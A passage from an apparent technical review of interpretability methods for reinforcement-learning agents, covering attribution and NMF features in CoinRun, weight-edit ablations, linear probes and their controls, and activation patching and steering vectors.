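They did intervene once on the input, by deleting the carrot from a Jumper frame. The frame came from a cluster described as touching the carrot below, and it stayed in that cluster after the deletion. They concluded that the cluster depends on the radar and distance bar in the corner of the screen. They tested only this frame, and they checked its cluster but not the agent's action. Still, the result resembles a pattern they saw in Ninja, where frames of the agent pacing back and forth on a ledge fell in the cluster for approaching the mushroom, even though a wall was in view but no mushroom.

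Even a convincing cluster is a set of states, not a part of the network, so it gives a researcher nothing specific to remove or overwrite.

### Looking for single units

*An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) made it easier to search for individual units. It introduced the Atari Zoo, a collection of networks trained by seven algorithms on 55 games, with at least three runs of each, and tools for examining them. One tool plays a video of every activation next to the game. With it, Such, Madhavan and colleagues noticed a unit in the third convolutional layer of a Seaquest agent that seemed to detect submarines. The patches of the screen that activated it most did show submarines. They found no such specialized unit in agents trained by two evolutionary algorithms, which improve a network by random changes and selection instead of gradients.

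The patches show what the unit responds to most strongly, but not whether the agent uses it. Silencing the unit and counting collisions with submarines would have been a simple test of whether the agent needs it. The only change Such and colleagues made inside the networks was to add random noise to all the convolutional weights at once, to compare how robust the algorithms' solutions were. That test can't isolate the effect of a single unit.

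They also read features directly from the weights, which is easiest in the first layer, where each weight applies to a pixel. Some first-layer filters in the gradient-trained networks looked like edge detectors, though less crisp than those in image classifiers. The weights on the latest of the four input frames were larger than those on earlier frames. In deeper layers, the ReLUs make it hard to tell from the weights alone what a unit will respond to. *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (2024) avoids this by using an agent without ReLUs. Each output of a bilinear layer is a sum of products of pairs of inputs, xᵀBx, so a researcher can split the matrix B into eigenvectors and rank them by eigenvalue without running any data through the network. A maze-solving agent could still solve mazes after all but the top eigenvector for actions in the final layer were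 deleted.

That result shows that one direction in the layer can be enough. Results like this need a baseline, though. In another test in the same paper, keeping two eigenvectors per channel in the last convolutional layer restored the agent's performance, but the agent could still solve mazes, more slowly, with the whole layer knocked out. The method also requires training an unusual network.

Occasionally, so few units are active that finding candidates is trivial. Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents whose convolutional layers kept their random initial weights. In a version of Pong without randomness, the next layer used as few as one to three of its 64 units, compared with 55 to 64 when the convolutional layers could learn. Removing the active units reduced the agents to random play, across four games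 and two implementations of PPO. But if only three units in a layer are active, all the information that later layers receive about the game has to pass through them. Removing them would ruin play whatever they represented, so this necessity test shows only that the agent depends on them.

### Tracing the value estimate back to hidden channels

Hilton and colleagues applied attribution to a hidden layer of their CoinRun network, instead of to its input pixels, to find features that affect the network's output. They split the network at the third convolutional layer and wrote the value estimate as V(x) = F(A(x)), where A maps a frame x to that layer's activations and F computes the value estimate from them.

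They then scored each activation with integrated gradients, using zero as the baseline and the layer's activations in place of the pixels:

attribution(x) = A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα

Hilton and colleagues approximated the integral with ten steps, α = 0.1, 0.2, …, 1. This gives one score for every channel at every grid position, and the scores add up to V(x) − F(0), the estimate minus what it would be if all the layer's activations were zero. For example, if F(0) is 0.93 and the estimate for the present frame is 0.95, the scores add up to 0.02, perhaps with +0.05 from a channel that responds to a coin and −0.03 from one that responds to a saw.

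These scores depend on the weights above the layer, so a channel that doesn't affect the value estimate gets a score of zero, however well it matches something in the game. But they can't replace an intervention, because the straight line from zero passes through scaled-down activations that may never occur in play, and a channel's score may differ from the change in value that removing the channel would cause. Hilton and colleagues could have applied the same formula to an action's score, but they concentrated on the value estimate. Their features are therefore candidates for what the critic uses, and the actor could rely on others.

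They next reduced the 32 channels to a handful of directions by non-negative matrix factorization (NMF). The procedure has four steps:

1. Sample a few thousand frames from play and compute the attributions for each.
2. Arrange them in a matrix M with one column per channel and one row for each grid position in each frame.
3. Put the positive and negative scores in separate rows, with the minus signs removed, because NMF accepts only non-negative numbers.
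4. Find two smaller non-negative matrices whose product is close to the original, M ≈ WH.

Each row of H is a direction, and W gives how much each direction contributes at each position. W and H have no negative entries, so directions cannot cancel each other out. The factorization does not use information about which grid positions are neighbours.

With four directions, the method produced features that Hilton and colleagues labelled as saws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or an enemy moving right. When they factorized the activations instead of the attributions, the method picked up many things that matter less to success, such as the edges of the screen and the corners of boxes.

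The directions were close to one-hot, so the method had mostly selected individual channels. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports a similar result for an agent that plays a box-pushing puzzle. Sparse autoencoders, which rebuild activations from a set of features with only a few active at once, found no interpretable features that single channels didn't already contain. For features that predicted the agent's actions, the channels were also more accurate, by an average of 5.9% on the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. In small convolutional policies, it is therefore worth checking individual channels before trying more elaborate methods.

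### Putting names to the directions

An NMF direction is a list of 32 numbers and doesn't come with a label. To label each direction, Hilton and colleagues searched the dataset for the frames and positions where it was most active, displayed the patch of the frame at each position, and wrote a label by hand. Some of the labels were uncertain, such as "Buzzsaw obstacle or platform".

Examples like these show only what activates a feature most strongly. Hilton later pointed out that the feature with that label often responds to platforms with no saw nearby, although all its examples contain one. A feature can also respond to different things in different parts of the screen. This version of CoinRun paints two small squares in the top left corner whose brightness encodes the agent's horizontal and vertical speed. When the researchers searched for the strongest example at each grid position separately,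 they found that the coin feature also responded to the horizontal-speed square when the agent was running right at full speed. Ablating this feature to test the role of coins would therefore also remove information about speed.

The researchers had also tried to synthesize examples with gradient-based feature visualization, which starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to increase a chosen unit's activation. This method can produce recognizable textures and objects when applied to image classifiers, but on the CoinRun network it produced featureless clouds of colour for every layer except the first. The researchers shifted the image randomly between steps, penalized extreme colours, tried other objectives and retrained the network on a version of the game with randomly generated graphics, but none of these changes made a noticeable difference.

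Their explanation is that CoinRun requires little visual ability. A network can recognize the game's few objects from small arrangements of pixels, and these shortcuts work on the frames that occur in play. The visualization method searches all possible images, and many that trigger the shortcuts look like nothing in the game. This explanation is plausible but untested. The same technique gave Such and colleagues mixed results on Atari agents. An image synthesized for one output of a Seaquest agent seemed to show a submarine and the seabed, but images synthesized for an ordinary DQN were not interpretable.

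After labelling the directions, Hilton and colleagues built an interface that shows the attributions frame by frame, and used it to explain errors. At one point the value estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for one time step, and the interface showed the coin feature responding to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall. At another point the estimate dropped from 94% to 85% because the saw feature responded to the agent itself, a grey-blue figure crouching against a mottled background. Neither error lasted long enough to affect the agent's behaviour. Repainting the shape or the figure would test these explanations, but the researchers did not report doing so.

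### Strange signs and unusual frames

As one would expect, the attributions usually showed coins raising the value estimate and saws lowering it. In one frame, however, the saw feature had a positive score at one position and a negative score at the next. Hilton and colleagues suspect that correlations between objects in the game are responsible. In their example, the estimate should rise by 2% when the end of the level comes into view, and a coin and a long wall always appear there together. A network could add 1% for each, or it could add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall.

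On ordinary levels these two networks would give the same estimates but different attributions. If someone moved the coin away from the wall, the coin and the bare wall would each raise the estimate by 1% in one network, while in the other the coin would raise it by 3% and the wall would lower it by 1%. So a positive attribution for coins in ordinary play is weak evidence about how the network would respond to a coin elsewhere.

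Positive and negative signs were also hard to interpret in the work on moved coins. Langosco and colleagues computed gradient maps of the value estimate over the pixels and found that saws sometimes seemed to have a positive influence, so they interpreted only the size of the scores. The scores for the end wall were at least as large as those for the coin.

Attributions are also less reliable in frames with extreme outputs. In the frame where the saw feature responded to the crouching agent, most features had large positive and negative scores at once, and much of the total lay outside the NMF directions. The factorization gives every frame equal weight, so a few unusual frames hardly affect which directions it finds. These are often the frames that someone investigating a failure most wants to understand.

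### Testing the features by editing weights

Hilton and colleagues tested two of their features by making the agent blind to them. Let v be the direction for saws, a vector with 32 entries. The matrix

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

removes the part of an activation vector that lies along v and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. The researchers multiplied the weights of the next layer by P, so that this layer could no longer receive anything along v. If v were exactly one-hot, the edit would be the same as cutting all the connections from one channel. They ran each network on 10,000 levels and counted failures by what the agent had collided with.

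| | Saws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Saw direction removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original network, saws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

This is a good necessity test, and each edit serves as a control for the other. Removing the saw direction made the agent hit saws and left its record against enemies about the same, while removing the enemy direction did the reverse. Comparing these edits with removing random directions, or other directions from the same factorization, would have made the test stronger.

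The last row provides a way to measure how much of the network's response to saws the direction carries. Making saws invisible raised failures by 31.83 percentage points, and the edit raised them by 12.39, about 39% as much. The researchers reached around 50% by repeating the edit before the agent's other abilities began to suffer. The remainder may come from other directions in the same layer that also respond to saws, since two of the 16 directions from the factorization of activations had saws in their labels.

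Hilton and colleagues write that the edits had no statistically measurable effects on the agent's other abilities. Their results for the saw edit support this. But after the edit for left-moving enemies, failures caused by right-moving enemies rose about eightfold, from 12 levels (0.12%) to 97 (0.97%). The difference is around eight standard errors, which is too large to be explained by chance.

Collisions with right-moving enemies may have increased because enemies turn around. An agent that fails to respond to an enemy coming from the right may still be in its way when the enemy reverses, and the collision then counts as one with a right-moving enemy. In that case the increase would be part of the intended effect. The direction may also carry some information about right-moving enemies, which would make the label too narrow. Separating the collisions in which the enemy had recently turned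 from those in which it hadn't would help to decide between these explanations, but they aren't separated in the published figures.

In their edits, Hilton and colleagues only removed features. They did not test a directed intervention, such as adding the saw direction to a patch of empty ground to see whether the agent would jump. The evidence for the label "saw" is therefore limited to the dataset examples and the pattern of failures.

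### The diversity hypothesis

All the readable features came from the third of the five convolutional layers. Hilton and colleagues noticed that this layer detects objects and their positions, and that CoinRun randomizes how objects are arranged. The game has only a handful of visual patterns, and the lower layers seemed to have memorized particular colour combinations. Its rules are few and fixed, and the higher layers seemed to hold mixtures of objects that were hard to decipher. The researchers proposed the "diversity hypothesis", which holds that interpretable features tend to appear at a level of abstraction if, and only if, the training data vary enough at that level.

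The argument for the "only if" part is that a feature must be general to be interpretable, and training doesn't push a network to learn general features when it can memorize. Hilton and colleagues expect the "if" part to hold often but not always, because a feature must also be useful for the task.

They tested the hypothesis by varying the number of training levels. They trained two networks for each number of levels and extracted eight features from each network. Two researchers scored how many features were interpretable, judging whether each one focused consistently on the same objects and whether its effect on the value estimate made sense. The table shows results averaged over the two networks, with scores also averaged over the two researchers.

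| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Range of the four scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% | 3.8–52.5% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% | 6.3–22.5% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% | 10.0–21.3% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% | 23.8–45.0% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% | 53.8–90.0% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% | 75.0–90.0% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% | 70.0–96.3% |

The trend is large, but the measurements are rough. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of features interpretable and the other judged 8.75%. Neither knew how many levels each network had trained on, but they could sometimes guess, because a network that has memorized its levels produces a smoother curve of value estimates. They also stopped scoring once the trend seemed clear, which could have exaggerated it. Hilton and colleagues call the results illustrative and the hypothesis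 "highly unproven".

Some of Hilton and colleagues' other results fit the diversity hypothesis poorly. Retraining on randomly generated graphics should have made the low-level features easier to visualize, but it did not. They suggest that diversity may have to be judged by what the task requires, since an agent that can tell objects apart by a few pixels doesn't need to learn more about how they look. This may be right, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute. In the main test, adding levels also improved performance on new levels, so the test can't show whether diversity makes features interpretable directly or only by forcing the network to generalize, as they propose. All the evidence comes from one game and depends on people's judgments of what counts as interpretable, though a feature that nobody can name may still do something systematic.

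### Choosing an agent, a layer and an environment

The hypothesis is still useful as advice about where to look. The thing a researcher hopes to find should vary during training, independently of anything that could be confused with it. If the environment has a fixed set of levels, there should probably be thousands. Pandey used ten CoinRun levels. The smallest set that Hilton and colleagues tried had 100, and their networks trained on sets near that size appeared to track irrelevant background objects. A quick check is to run the agent on new levels before examining its hidden layers. In the table, most features were interpretable only in networks that completed at least 97% of new levels.

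The best layer to start with is probably the one whose level of abstraction matches what varies. That layer is easier to find in a shallow network. Hilton and colleagues cut the design they adapted from 12 convolutional layers to five. They thought this mattered more than any of their other changes to the design, because it concentrated the object features in one layer instead of spreading them over several and mixing them with less readable ones. But a network simplified for study may differ from the ones people use.

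It also helps to study several agents trained in the same way. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that retraining with a different random seed can change an agent's behaviour in unfamiliar mazes of this sort. An apparent preference for shape depended on which of the screen's colour channels the network happened to use to detect the goal. A feature found in a single network may therefore be an accident of its seed. Hilton and colleagues trained two networks for each number of levels but reported weight edits for only one network.

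### The coin feature when the coin moves

Ordinary CoinRun fails one of these requirements, because its coin always appears at the end wall. The researchers who first moved the coin also tested Hilton and colleagues' published network on levels with moved coins. That network ignored the coin, as their own agent had, even though it had a clear coin feature and a positive attribution for coins.

They used the same attribution tools to find out what had happened to the feature. On levels with moved coins, the coin generally no longer received positive attribution. When they ran the factorization again on frames from these levels, no direction responded to coins alone. Several directions had many coins among their examples, but these were mixed with saws or coloured ground. They considered these results somewhat inconclusive. The value estimate over one playthrough gave a clearer result, rising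 far more near the right-hand wall than near the coin.

Hilton agreed that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level but raised several objections to the attribution experiment. The network was trained on the original CoinRun, while the levels with moved coins came from the Procgen version, which lacks the painted speed squares, so the coin's position was not the only unfamiliar thing in the frames. The researchers had also used these levels both to choose the directions and to compute the attributions. If the coin feature still had a weak effect, the factorization might have missed it and found other features instead. Hilton suggested choosing the directions on ordinary levels and then measuring their attributions on the new ones. The many coins among the examples could also be misleading, because coins may appear in most of a direction's strongest examples even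 if the direction gives them only a small weight.

Another objection concerns the attribution formula, which multiplies an activation by an average gradient. A coin's score can fall because the lower layers no longer detect the coin, which reduces the activation, or because the upper layers no longer add value for it, which reduces the gradient. Hilton thought it was probably a mixture of the two. The experiment reported only the product, and reporting the two factors separately would show how much each contributes.

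Even with these corrections, the experiment would provide evidence about the critic, not about how the agent chooses actions. Editing out the coin direction on ordinary levels would test the actor, as long as the edit preserved the speed information that the same direction carries. If the agent still ran to the end as reliably as before, that would suggest it did not need to see the coin. Hilton and colleagues reported edits only for hazards, where mistakes show up as collisions. Langosco and colleagues did not edit hidden layers in their paper.

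## Testing with a probe whether a layer carries a quantity

To use a probe, a researcher picks a quantity, such as the height of the ball in Pong, and trains the probe to predict it from a layer's activations. If the predictions are good on new data, the layer carries information about that quantity, even if no single unit represents it. With clustering and attribution, by contrast, a person chooses a label after analyzing the network's activity. Researchers have used probes to look for planned moves in a Sokoban agent, chess concepts in AlphaZero and memories in recurrent policies.

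### Building and scoring a probe

Suppose the question is whether the third convolutional layer of a CoinRun network carries the fact that an enemy is close ahead. The procedure has five steps:

1. Define the quantity precisely enough for a program to compute it from the game's state, such as "an enemy is within three tiles to the agent's right".
2. Let the agent play several hundred levels, and save the layer's activations h and the true label y for every frame.
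3. Freeze the policy, so that fitting the probe cannot add anything to the layer.
4. Fit a linear probe to most of the episodes.
5. Score it on the remaining episodes.

If the quantity has several classes, the probe's predicted probabilities are

p = softmax(Ah + b)

where fitting adjusts the matrix A and the constants b. With a yes-or-no label, this amounts to logistic regression. If the quantity is a number, the prediction is ŷ = w·h + b, and fitting chooses w and b to minimize

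Σ (ŷ − y)² + λ‖w‖²

The penalty λ keeps the weights small. Setting it to zero gives ordinary least squares.

All frames from an episode have to go in the same set, either training or test, because neighbouring frames are almost identical. Otherwise the probe can do well on a test frame by having memorized the frame before it.

Plain accuracy is a poor score when one answer is rare. If an enemy is close in 5% of frames, a probe that always answers "no" is 95% accurate. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on frames with and without a close enemy, so the same probe gets 50%. Another common score, AUROC, is the chance that the probe ranks a random "yes" frame above a random "no" frame, so random guessing also gets 50%. When the probe predicts a number, the usual score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average.

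### What each control rules out

A high score may have little to do with what the policy learned, because the quantity may already be easy to read from the screen. Training a probe on the raw observation can check this. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) ran this control on two world models, networks that predict a game's next frames instead of choosing actions. In Breakout, a linear probe on raw pixels predicted the paddle's position with an R² of 0.9989. The best layer of one world model scored almost the same, 0.9994, so its score is no evidence that the model learned to track the paddle.

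For the ball's horizontal position, that model scored 0.85 and raw pixels scored −1.31. A negative score on new frames usually means the probe has overfitted. Zhang's probes on shuffled labels also scored about −0.5, whereas a well-penalized probe would score close to 0. The pixel baseline may therefore understate what a linear probe can read from the screen.

A probe on an untrained network with the same architecture shows how well the quantity can be decoded before the network has learned anything. Convolutional filters with random weights still preserve a lot of the image, so this baseline can be high.

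**Shuffled labels** give each frame the label of some other frame. If the probe still scores above chance on held-out data, that points to a leak between the training and test sets. But shuffling does not test whether the probe is memorizing something that recurs in both sets. Hewitt and Liang (2019) designed **control labels** to test this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed a language model for parts of speech and, as a control, gave each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The probe could learn these tags only by memorizing them word by word. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

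Selectivity depended heavily on probe size. A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on real tags and 71.2% accurate on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units was 97.3% and 92.8% accurate, respectively, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Cutting that layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on real tags by 0.1 points.

Control labels for a game need to vary with whatever a probe could exploit, such as the agent's progress through a level. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) has a design for sequences that would also work for games. One control gives every position a fixed random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so a probe that does better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones must be using more than position.

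The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity as a sign that a representation really encodes the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022), however, questions whether success on random labels is due to the probe alone, since the representation may make those labels easier to learn. Its own probe reached 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective of those compared, although another test in the paper suggested the opposite. Selectivity is probably more useful for choosing a probe's size than for judging whether a layer encodes a property.

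The last control is **data from outside the agent's own play**. A trained agent visits a narrow range of states, in which quantities that normally vary separately may be correlated. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, trained agents to steer small machines whose internal state the experimenter knew but the agent could not see. Allchin scores a probe by its recovery, (acc − maj)/(1 − maj), where acc is the probe's accuracy and maj is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. In a task that required tracking a remainder after division by five, recovery was 0.48 on the agent's own play and 0.26 on random play. But random play may rarely reach the situations the policy handles well, so *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) probes on both random and expert episodes.

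### A readable quantity that the action ignores

A probe can pass all these controls and still find something that the policy doesn't use to choose actions. Take an invented CoinRun network with two hidden units. One, h₁, is 1 when the end wall is in view and 0 otherwise, and the other, h₂, does the same for the coin. In 1,000 held-out frames from ordinary levels, 300 show both objects, 690 show neither, 6 show only the wall and 4 show only the coin. The score for "jump right" exceeds the score for "right" by

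z = 6h₁ − 3

If these are the only two actions, the agent jumps 95% of the time when the wall is in view and 5% of the time when it isn't. The coin unit has no effect on the action. The table compares this network with one that has only the wall unit, and reports balanced accuracy for the probes.

| | Wall and coin units | Wall unit only |
|---|---|---|
| Wall probe, ordinary levels | 100% | 100% |
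| Coin probe, ordinary levels | 100% | 98.9% |
| Coin probe, coin placed independently of the wall | 100% | 50% |
| Chance of a jump at the wall | 95% | 95% |
| The same, with h₁ set to zero | 5% | 5% |
| The same, with h₂ set to zero | 95% | no such unit |

On ordinary levels, the coin probe scores almost perfectly even in a network without a coin unit, because the wall's position predicts the coin's so well. Moving the coin lowers the score, which reveals that the probe was relying on the wall. In the network with both a coin unit and a wall unit, no rearrangement of the game lowers the score, even though the action ignores the coin. To discover that, the researcher has to look at what happens to the action when the coin unit changes.

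A real network might keep such a unit because the critic uses it, or because training did not remove it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found the same pattern in trained language models, where probes for properties such as a verb's tense scored about equally well whether or not the model's task required the property.

### Atari games labelled from console memory

An Atari 2600 keeps its working state in 128 bytes of memory, so exact labels are easy to obtain. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) used annotated copies of the games' code to identify the bytes that hold information such as object positions, the score and the remaining bricks. This gave them 308 state variables across 22 games. They dropped variables that hardly varied, then trained a linear probe for each of the others on 35,000 frames and tested it on 10,000, with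 no frame in both sets. A byte has 256 possible values, so each probe was a 256-way classifier.

Their main aim was to compare ways of training a network without rewards, including a new one called ST-DIM. In an appendix, they also probed PPO agents, using the 256 features from which each agent computes its action scores and value estimate. The table gives average F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1.

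| Source of the features | Frames from random play | Frames from a trained agent's play |
|---|---|---|
| None (always the most common value) | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Untrained network | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| PPO agent | not reported | 0.27 |
| ST-DIM | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Network trained on the labels | 0.82 | 0.78 |

The untrained network scored higher than the PPO agent in 20 of the 22 games and tied with it in Asteroids. The PPO agent was ahead only in Tennis, at 0.66 to 0.25. If it had been compared only with guessing, its score of 0.27 would have looked like evidence that it had learned to represent the game. In Pong, its features scored 0.09, even though it averaged 21 points, the most a player can score in a game.

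The action scores are a linear function of the probed features, so the layer needs to hold only the information that separates one move from another. In Pong, that might be whether the ball is above or below the paddle. Training may therefore remove information that random filters would have passed along. The scoring is also strict, because it penalizes a one-pixel error as much as placing the ball on the other side of the screen. The network trained on the labels scored 0.87 in Pong, so a layer of this size can hold exact positions, but PPO training did not require the agent to learn them. Probing for a rough position, or for the ball's height relative to the paddle, would be a fairer test of what the agent uses. Anand and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

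### Flags and teammates in Capture the Flag

Probes were more successful on agents in a three-dimensional team game. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents to play Capture the Flag on procedurally generated maps in a modified version of the shooter Quake III Arena. Each team tries to carry the other's flag back to its own base. The agents saw only pixels and had a recurrent state that updated on two timescales.

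The researchers wrote 40 yes-or-no questions, such as "Do I have the flag?", and asked each about five moments from the recent past to the near future, which made 200 features. They fitted logistic regressions to predict the answers from the agent's recurrent state in 4.5 million game situations, weighting yes and no answers equally, and tested them on held-out episodes. For "both flags are stray", meaning that both have been dropped away from their bases, the AUROC was 91%, compared with 70% for a weaker agent trained only against copies of itself. Features about the agent's own base became readable early in training, before features about tagging opponents and about its teammate.

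Jaderberg and colleagues also looked for single units that matched a feature, by finding the one unit and threshold that best separated "yes" from "no". They called a unit distinctly selective if this rule was more than 97% accurate over 100 episodes. The main agent had four such units and the self-play agent had two. One was active when the agent's teammate held the flag. That information was spread over many units after 45,000 training games and had become concentrated in one by about 200,000. Because the 97% rule uses plain accuracy, an uninformative unit could pass it for a situation that occurs in less than 3% of time steps, since always answering "no" would be accurate enough.

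The researchers say an agent "has knowledge" of a feature if a probe can predict it accurately. They included an untrained agent as a useful baseline. But the game displays the flags' status on the screen, so a probe on the pixels would help show which features the agent had to work out or remember. They did not report silencing any of the selective units, so it is unclear whether the agent used them to play.

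### What a failed probe shows

A failed probe shows only that this kind of probe, trained on this much data, could not read the quantity from that layer. The layer may still hold the quantity in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Suppose two units are each 0 or 1, and the quantity is "yes" when exactly one of them is 1. No linear probe can get more than three of the four combinations right, but a probe with a small hidden layer can get all four, and so could the next layers of the policy. Zhang found a large gap of this kind in one layer of a Breakout world model, where a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position had an R² of −0.27 and a non-linear probe had 0.91.

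A linear probe can fail because of how researchers label a quantity, even when the layer carries it. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) discusses a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Non-linear probes recovered the board from the network's activations, and linear probes also succeeded once researchers labelled the squares "mine" and "theirs" instead of "black" and "white".

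A larger probe can detect more kinds of encoding, but it is also more able to compute the quantity itself instead of reading it from the layer. Hewitt and Liang note that if a layer preserves all the information in its input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. Reporting results for both smaller and larger probes shows this trade-off. Training a network with the policy's architecture directly on the labels also helps. If that network learns the quantity, the architecture is a less likely explanation for a probe's failure on the policy.

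Allchin trained networks on 153 randomly generated machines, some using labels for the hidden state and others by reward. The networks trained on labels learned to track the hidden state almost perfectly, but in the policies trained by reward, a linear probe's average recovery of the state was below 0.5 for 106 machines. A non-linear probe still failed on 103 of those 106, and on 100 when the data came from random play. This is fairly strong evidence that these policies had not learned to track the full state, much stronger than a single failed linear probe would have been.

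### From reading a quantity to showing its use

Even when a policy does use the quantity, the direction that the probe finds may be the wrong one to edit. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain why for regression probes. Consider directions whose activations are uncorrelated with one another. The probe's weight on each is

weight = c / (σ² + λ/n)

where c is the direction's covariance with the quantity, σ² is its variance and n is the number of samples. Suppose that the network uses a direction with variance 1 and covariance 0.5, and ignores another with variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. Without a penalty the weights are 0.5 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the direction the network ignores. With λ/n at 0.1, they are about 0.45 and 0.01.

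Emneby and colleagues tested this on a small transformer trained to predict symbols from a random process. On held-out data, the unpenalized probe had about a tenth of the error of the best penalized probe, but steering the network along the unpenalized probe's direction barely changed the output. Steering along the penalized probe's direction mostly worked. They recommend choosing the penalty strength λ by the effect of steering, because held-out accuracy can favour the wrong probe. They tested only this network and one language model, and no policies. Ordinary least squares, which has no penalty, is still used, including for the linear probes in *Understanding the limits of latent world models*.

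Allchin tested whether policies use a state that a probe can read from their activations. One task rewarded the agent if a sequence of symbols ended in 101, and a linear probe could read the hidden state well. Allchin then edited the activations along the probe's direction to represent a different state, and checked whether the agent's preferred action changed to the one that state called for. Across five training runs, it did in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with 4% to 7% for edits of the same size in random directions. In two of the runs, the probe's direction did no better than random ones. The policies in those runs may not use the state, or may use it through a direction that the probe missed.

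Recent papers on language models argue that decoding a quantity from a layer does not show that the model uses it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that many probes can reach the same accuracy with different directions, so accuracy alone cannot show which direction the model uses, if any. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) found that the features closest to a truthfulness probe's direction need not be the ones that drive the model's answers. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) calls decodability "a property of a reader" and treats control of behaviour as a separate, causal question. It tried to test that control by steering along the probe's gradient, but this changed none of 400 answers, even at the position where the edit was supposed to work, so the paper drew no conclusion about whether the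 model used the information.

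## Changing hidden activations and choosing the controls

Testing whether a policy uses a quantity that a probe can read requires changing activations in the layer that carries it. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) describes probing followed by intervention as a two-step method and traces it to studies of networks that play chess and Sokoban. In the second step, the researcher runs the policy on a frame, replaces some of the activations in one layer, and lets the remaining layers compute the output from the altered values. If h is the original set of activations, ĥ the altered set and F the remaining layers, the effect of the edit is F(ĥ) − F(h).

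### Four kinds of edit

| Edit | New activations | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | h_i ← c, where c is zero, the unit's average or its value on a random frame | Does the behaviour need what this unit carries? | Necessity test |
| Activation patching | h_i(x) ← h_i(x′) | Does this unit carry the difference between frames x and x′? | Necessity test or directed intervention, depending on the direction of copying |
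| Direct edit | h ← h + (t − w·h) w / ‖w‖² | Does the policy act as if the quantity were t? | Directed intervention |
| Steering vector | h ← h + αv, where v is the average of h over one set of frames minus its average over another | Does a push in this direction shift behaviour in many states? | Directed intervention, if the researcher predicted the shift |

The CoinRun weight edit was an ablation of a direction instead of a single unit.

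Activation patching takes three runs, as Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. For example, two CoinRun frames might differ only in whether an enemy stands ahead. The researcher runs the policy on each frame and saves the activations, then runs it again on one frame with channel 12's activations copied from the other. Copying from the empty frame into the enemy frame tests whether channel 12 is necessary for the jump. Copying the other way tests whether it is sufficient to cause a jump on empty ground. If the score for jumping is 2 with the enemy, −1 without it and 1.4 after patching the empty frame, the patch restores (1.4 + 1)/(2 + 1) = 80% of the difference.

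Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, ran a sound classifier on a recording of rain, but replaced one early module's output with its output from a recording of a vacuum cleaner. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the classifier changed its answer. Replacing the output of any one of the first three such modules was enough to change the answer.

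Patching every unit in a network takes one run per unit. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each activation's change by the gradient of the output, ΔM ≈ ∂M/∂h · (h(x′) − h(x)). This is useful for choosing what to patch, but gradients only describe small changes, so promising units still need a real patch.

In a direct edit, w can be a probe's weights, in which case the formula moves h just far enough for the probe to output t. The edit has the same weaknesses as the probe, including the risk that the network doesn't use the probe's direction. A researcher can also set one channel at one grid position to a chosen value without using a probe, as in some of the maze experiments in the next section.

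A steering vector averages over many frames, so most details of individual frames cancel out, but any consistent difference between the two sets of frames remains, even an unintended one. If enemies mostly appear late in a level, a vector built from frames with and without enemies will also contain information about progress through the level.

A channel can pass a sufficiency test and fail a necessity test, and *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that this can happen to every channel in a group at once. Suppose an agent jumps when a score is positive, and in one frame two channels each contribute −0.5 to it, for a total of −1. In another frame, each contributes +1. Patching either channel from the second frame into the first raises the total to 0.5 and the agent jumps, so each channel passes the sufficiency test. Zeroing either channel in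 the first frame raises the total only to −0.5 and the agent still does not jump, so each channel fails the necessity test.

### Why the replacement value matters

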